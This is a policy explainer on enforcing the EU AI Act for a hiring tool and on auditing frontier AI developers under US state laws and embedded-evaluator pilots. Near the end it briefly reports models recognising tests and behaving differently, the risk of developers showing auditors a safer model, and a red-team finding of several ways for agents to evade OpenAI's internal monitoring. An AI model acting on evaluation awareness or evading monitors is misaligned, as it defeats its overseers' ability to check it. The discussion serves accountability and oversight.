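CERRE finds it less clear what happens when an employer extends a tool from entry-level jobs to all jobs, or lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings. The vendor can prevent many disputes about these changes by testing several cut-offs and stating which range of cut-offs and which types of job its assessment covers.

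### Small updates and connected systems

In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE wants routine updates to remain outside the rule, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems. Its paper belongs to the same industry-supported series as Schnurr's, and the sponsors would benefit from this exemption. But the concern is reasonable, since a vendor that expects a new assessment after every repair has a reason to delay repairs.

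Under a lenient rule, small changes can add up. Suppose the vendor accepts any update that loses less than one percentage point of accuracy from the previous version. Eight updates that each lose half a point would take the tool from 91% to 87%, below its minimum of 88%, even though each one would pass. The vendor should therefore compare each update with the version it originally assessed. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra work.

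An update to one AI system can also cause a failure in another. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets stricter alarm limits for patients the first has classed as high-risk. If the provider of the first system recalibrates its risk scores, the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system hasn't changed. Each provider could correctly conclude that it had made no substantial modification, so someone at the hospital has to test the systems together.

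### What makes a changed system the same system

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, approaches the question through the philosophy of artefacts. On this account, three things determine an AI system's identity:

- its function
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the properties it must have, such as accuracy and fairness, and how to measure them
- its "trustworthiness level", meaning how well it meets that profile at a given time

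A system remains the same system if none of the three changes. Ferrario argues that the AI Act broadly follows this logic, since it sets a purpose and requirements at the start and requires a new assessment when a change affects them. But the Act has no overall measure of the level.

The main criticism is that the Act gives no explicit test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. The question could arise if a vendor sold one CV tool under two names, or if an authority found a fault at one employer and had to decide whether other customers needed the repair. Ferrario would compare the two systems' purpose, profile and current level, and would apply evidence about one to the other only if all three matched.

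Ferrario's test works better for deciding whether evidence carries over than for deciding who needs a repair. An accuracy of 91% at one employer may not hold at another with different applicants, so a strict comparison is sensible for evidence. But two employers can run identical software and measure different levels because their applicants differ. Under the test, the vendor could argue that these are different systems and that a fault found at one does not concern the other. An authority deciding who needs a repair should first identify which customers share the faulty component.

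Ferrario also proposes combining the properties into one score with a few broad levels, and considering reassessment when a system drops to a lower level. This would prevent an alarm over every small fluctuation. But depending on the weights, better cybersecurity could offset a rise in the number of women wrongly rejected. Ferrario would make vendors declare and justify the weights, but a separate minimum for each property is safer.

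### Post-market monitoring

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check whether the system still complies. The provider must base this work on a monitoring plan that is part of the technical file.

The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation. Both are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start for the CV tool. Without a common format, authorities will also find it harder to compare vendors, which is why Ferrario wants standardised reporting.

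The vendor's contract with the employer should specify which figures on recruiters' decisions and applicants' complaints the employer sends the vendor, how often, and who acts on them.

### A drift measure with a threshold

Drift means that the data a system receives, or the results it produces, move away from those in the original assessment. Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to detect it in credit scores. The vendor divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of applicants at the time of the assessment, b, with its share this month, c:

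PSI = sum over all bands of (c − b) × ln(c / b)

The figures below are invented. The cut-off for an interview is 55.

| Score | Share at assessment | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 30% | 38% | 0.019 |
| 20–39 | 40% | 39% | 0.000 |
| 40–54 | 20% | 17% | 0.005 |
| 55–69 | 7% | 4% | 0.017 |
| 70–100 | 3% | 2% | 0.004 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.045** |

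A common rule of thumb in credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable. That limit would be too lax here, because the share of applicants above the cut-off has fallen from 10% to 6%. With about 3,300 applications a month and 2,000 in the original test, chance alone would typically produce a PSI of about 0.003. The vendor therefore sets its threshold at 0.03.

If a result is above 0.03, the vendor runs its fixed test set through the live tool within five working days. If the test scores have changed, the software has changed, and the vendor goes back to the last version that passed. If the scores are the same, the applicants have probably changed, perhaps because a new advertisement attracted less qualified people.

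Meanwhile, a second recruiter who cannot see the scores re-reads every application scored 40–54 before a rejection letter goes out. At this month's volume, that is about 570 applications, or 28 hours of work. The re-reading ends when the vendor explains the shift and confirms that accuracy on recent applications is still at least 88%.

The index cannot show whether the tool treats anyone unfairly. If scores fall for women and rise for men, the overall distribution may barely change, so the employer still needs its monthly comparison between groups.

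### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For a hiring tool, the most likely kind is unlawful discrimination.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

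| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Suppose the employer discovers on 3 October 2028 that 800 applicants with scanned CVs, most of them with foreign degrees, received rejection letters without a review. If this amounts to unlawful discrimination, the vendor must report it by 18 October, or within two days if it counts as a widespread infringement. The vendor may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

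The vendor must then investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, however, it may not alter the tool in a way that could hide the cause. It should save a copy of the faulty version, and the employer can stop sending letters in the meantime. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, and must pass reports about fundamental rights to the bodies that protect those rights.

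The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that looks for problems will have more to report than one that does not. An authority should therefore consider inspecting a vendor that has reported no incidents and has no monitoring results. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

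### What happens in an inspection

An authority can open an investigation on its own initiative, without waiting for an incident report. The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out what the authority may then obtain.

| What the authority wants | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The vendor's documentation | Relevant and necessary for the authority's task |
| Training, validation and test data | The same, with remote access where appropriate and secure |
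| Source code | A reasoned request, the code is necessary to assess compliance with the technical requirements, and tests and checks of the data and documentation have proved insufficient or run out |

Article 74's right of access to documentation and data applies to providers. To get the employer's logs and rejection letters, the authority can use the EU's general market surveillance law, which lets it demand documents and make unannounced visits. That law also lets officials obtain a product under a cover identity and examine it. Article 74 allows officials to carry out both unannounced and undercover checks remotely, so an official could pose as a customer and submit test CVs online.

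In the case of the 800 applicants, the official could submit a scanned CV to a test copy of the system and see it send the rejection letter without a review. This would prove the fault, so the official would have no grounds to demand the source code. If the fault appeared only when the system was busy and the official could not reproduce it, the code might be the only way to find the cause. The code would be less useful for explaining why a language model gives foreign degrees low scores, because the model learned to do so from data.

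Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority for information about a system. Under the 2026 amendment, the authority must obtain that information from the vendor or employer if necessary. If an equality body cannot tell from the documents whether discrimination occurred, it can also ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

If the tool does not comply, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also ends use by existing customers. The vendor must correct every affected copy on the EU market, which could cause disputes because there is no test for whether two copies count as the same tool. If the vendor fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the tool.

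Fifteen working days is little time to retrain and test a model. A vendor that has archived an earlier version with good results can return to that version while it repairs the current one. The order alone does not give the 800 applicants a new decision, so they may still have to rely on discrimination law.

A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the 2026 amendment extended this to small mid-caps. A small vendor with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €400,000, while a large company with a turnover of €2 billion would face up to €20 million. Breaches of the main duties for high-risk systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

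An employer should take care with routine answers. If it tells an inspector that a recruiter reviews every rejection, it is making a factual claim that the log may disprove, even if it copied the sentence from its policy.

### Systems under the AI Office

Besides AI that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine, the AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The amended Article 75 leaves four kinds of these systems to national authorities:

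- AI in regulated products
- AI for critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI for the administration of justice

For very large platforms and search engines, a recital makes the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act the AI Office's starting point. Weak audits could therefore give the office a poor initial understanding of the risks. Officials may use information gathered under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

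The AI Office can request information informally or by a binding decision. A company may ignore an informal request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The office can also order a company to preserve data, appoint outside auditors, and make a company's promises to improve legally binding. If a company refuses an inspection or ignores a binding decision, the office can impose payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The office must publish its decisions on fines and binding promises.

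This arrangement can split a single case between the AI Office and the national authority that still supervises the employer. If the national authority suspects a violation by a vendor that trained its own language model, it has to ask the AI Office to act. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, during which the employer would reject another 12,000 applicants.

### Readiness in late 2026

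*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the Commission's list of national contacts, updated on 7 September, still showed several member states with no designated authority and others awaiting final approval. Brinsa writes for a consultancy, but the list comes from the Commission. The national authorities and the Commission meet in the European AI Board. Its September agenda included enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance.

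To inspect the CV tool, a designated authority still needs people who can re-run a model and recognise discrimination in hiring. The amendment provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

Authorities can already enforce the Act's bans and transparency duties. They cannot bring a case over the requirements for recruitment tools until those start to apply in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly they will interpret terms such as "appropriate" accuracy.

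### The FTC's subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies under existing consumer protection law rather than AI-specific rules. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands do not establish that either company broke the law.

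The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can judge a company against the company's own public statements. If the CV vendor advertised that "a person reviews every rejection" and knew this was false, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without deciding how much human oversight a hiring tool needs. A vendor that promised nothing would be harder to challenge for deception, but the FTC could still argue that the vendor's conduct was unfair.

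The two approaches also differ in the evidence they can use. The FTC can subpoena only records that exist, so if the vendor never logged the recruiters' decisions, the agency may have to reconstruct them from emails and testimony. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that cannot record the relevant events breaches Article 12, even if an inspector never determines how many applicants it harmed.

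## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

The FTC can hold a company to its own public statements. Three US states use a similar idea in their laws on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These laws require a large developer to publish a framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and then follow it. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework, but the developer decides which commitments to put in it.

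### Frameworks written by the auditee

California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds itself. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

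This arrangement rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to run 200 simulated cyberattacks with every new model and to hold back any model that succeeds more than 20 times. Another promises to "test models as appropriate". An auditor can catch the first developer breaking its promise, but almost anything the second developer does would satisfy its own.

AI developers "kind of write their own rules", says Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the auditing institute AVERI, in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Large online platforms also define terms for their auditors, but the law at least sets the underlying duty, such as handling complaints in a timely manner.

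### What each law lets an outsider check

DLA Piper (2026) considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar, except that only Illinois requires an audit. The Illinois law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). The EU's rules for general-purpose models give the regulator more power.

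| Rules | Record required | Who sees it | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Framework, transparency reports on new models, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The public sees the framework and transparency reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the rest | None required | $1 million per violation |
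| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The public sees the framework and transparency reports. A new state office receives the safety reports | None required | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from January 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report | The public sees a summary and a redacted audit report, which also go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | Independent audit every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
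| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Technical documentation. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter add a framework and a report on each model | Mainly the AI Office | The Commission can evaluate the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, the easiest violations to prove are failures to produce required documents. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives the examples of a developer failing to publish its framework or to report a critical safety incident. Showing that a developer broke its framework requires internal records, which the public does not see.

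A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). An investigator who obtains that version can therefore check whether the developer redacted the document honestly.

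Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, made the risk assessments for internal models confidential, and exempted developers' false statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California Legislature. They also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

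New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The office might use this power to demand more specific records without a new law. The office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk.

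From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). According to Carahsoft, a software reseller that summarised the law, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

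To "assess" internal controls could mean testing their design or testing their operation, so readers of the first reports should check which the auditor did. Even an operating test gives limited evidence, because developers release few models. By the formula for clean samples, five releases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating risks to society as a whole. The maximum fine for a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, far above the American limits.

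The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for these developers to show that they comply. It gives no presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

Some of the Code's commitments are easy to turn into controls. Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities. An auditor can verify that each one has a named holder and then ask whether the person in charge of assurance has ever received the computing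 time they requested.

### From a promise to a failing result

A typical commitment is "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release." As with the duties for the CV tool, someone has to split this commitment into parts to make it testable. Here is one possible control for cyberattacks, in which all the figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of testing, who does not report to the product team |
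| Trigger | The developer proposes a model version for release or for wide internal use |
| Action | Staff let that exact version attack 20 simulated company networks, ten times each, with its safeguards switched off |
| Threshold | If more than 20 of the 200 attacks succeed, the developer holds the model back until stronger safeguards have passed their own test |
| Record | The model's digital fingerprint, the tools and time it had, full transcripts, the results, and a signed and dated decision |

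The trigger includes internal use because a developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do. The auditor checks the released model against the recorded fingerprint, reads a sample of transcripts to see whether the results are right, and repeats some of the attacks.

| What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|
| 12 attacks succeeded, and the decision came before the release of the same version | Pass |
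| 12 attacks succeeded, but the developer then trained the model for two more weeks and released it without a new test | Fail, because nobody tested the released version |
| 27 attacks succeeded, and the developer released the model with its usual safeguards | Fail |
| 27 attacks succeeded, and the developer raised its limit to 30 before release | Pass under the new framework, but the auditor should report the change prominently |

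The last case is possible because developers can revise their frameworks. In Illinois, a developer must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, according to Skadden. The public might therefore learn about the higher limit only after the release. An auditor should record which version of the framework applied on the day of the decision.

A developer can also pass with a threshold that is too lax. If a model succeeds in 8% of its attacks, about 16 of the 200 will succeed, which is within the limit. But a real attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%.

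A test can be too easy, for example if staff gave the model poor tools or too little time. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, as joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI demonstrated (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

Thresholds for some other risks are much harder to apply than a count of successful attacks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

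METR had extensive non-public data and still could not give a clear yes or no, partly because nobody can directly observe how fast research would have gone without AI. A developer that relies on such a threshold should therefore state in advance which measurements would count as crossing it, and what it will do if they are ambiguous.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR's reviews are voluntary, and each developer sets the terms. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

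Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR may tell readers whether it considers the redactions justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

Three weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it had to accept broader redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

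The British Parliament's business and science committee asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026). White summarised METR's findings that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. She wrote that the withheld evidence could help competitors, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

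The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026)). His request points to a weakness in Anthropic's argument, since commercial secrecy is a good reason not to publish the evidence but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Without such access, an outsider has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see.

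### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has moved in the same direction, but less far. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text (METR (2026)). In September the company named four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and one of the principles gives it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because criminals could exploit them, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a safety promise.

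On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its six-week pilot in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Transluce reviews selected internal tests of how models behave, and works with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
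- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests it refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may cover a developer's newest and strongest models. The board committee will learn of any problem in these models, but customers and lawmakers may not.

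Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This lets OpenAI keep an uncomfortable remark out of a report if no document supports it, although Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule has some justification, since financial auditors do not rely on conversations alone either.

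METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably compares this to contract work, so it should not count as a fourth independent audit.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme falls far short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

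### Four levels of assurance

Developers can advertise both a six-week review and a deep investigation as independent assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers can quickly tell the two apart.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best practice of early 2026 |
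| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole organisation | The company's practices, and not only one model, support its safety claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across systems, processes and risks | The claims hold across the company with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
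| AAL-4 | Designs the audit to withstand deception by the company | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The Decoder describes the top level as "treaty-grade", which suggests evidence strong enough for countries to rely on in an agreement. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss deception in an interview as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could similarly show auditors a safer version of a model than the one it uses.

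By these definitions, Transluce's pilot is probably close to AAL-1, because OpenAI chooses the material and the subject is narrow. METR's work inside Anthropic could approach AAL-2 if the team examines the company's decisions as well as its models. A developer could not honestly use either to claim that an auditor had ruled out deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of confirming the company's, and to state the conditions under which a conclusion expires. For the cyberattack test, the conclusion could expire as soon as the developer trains the model further. Their paper has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but it openly acknowledges the gap between present practice and the two highest levels.

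### False comfort or needed practice

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

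Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident examiners in large banks, but a bank cannot end its examiners' access when they become inconvenient. METR once said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight (*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*). The danger is that lawmakers will see six outsiders in an office and conclude that they no longer need to require audits.

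Brundage and colleagues point out that much of the relevant information is confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so publishing more will not be enough and somebody has to learn how to audit these companies. They propose accreditation for auditors, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a public body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Independence will still be hard to achieve. AVERI, which Brundage founded to promote such audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies.

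The best evidence that access is valuable is the faults outsiders have already found. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks in which two researchers tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring one kind of training run at all. No published framework would have revealed that gap, which the researchers found by testing a real control in operation. OpenAI now monitors every training run of that kind for its most capable models, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

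The pilots are already useful for finding faults, but they are weak grounds for assuring the public that a developer is safe, because an assessor that finds nothing may have looked only where the developer allowed. Gyges is right that access by permission cannot replace a legal duty, but refusing such access now would leave too few people able to carry out that duty. Illinois will need auditors who understand frontier models by January 2028, and almost nobody can gain that experience outside the companies that develop them.

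Illinois requires developers to have an audit but still lets them choose the auditor. The attorney general could learn a good deal by asking each developer which firms it approached, what access it offered them and why it dropped any of them. If an auditor publicly reported a serious failure and the developer hired it again the following year, that would be better evidence of independence than any clause in the auditor's contract.
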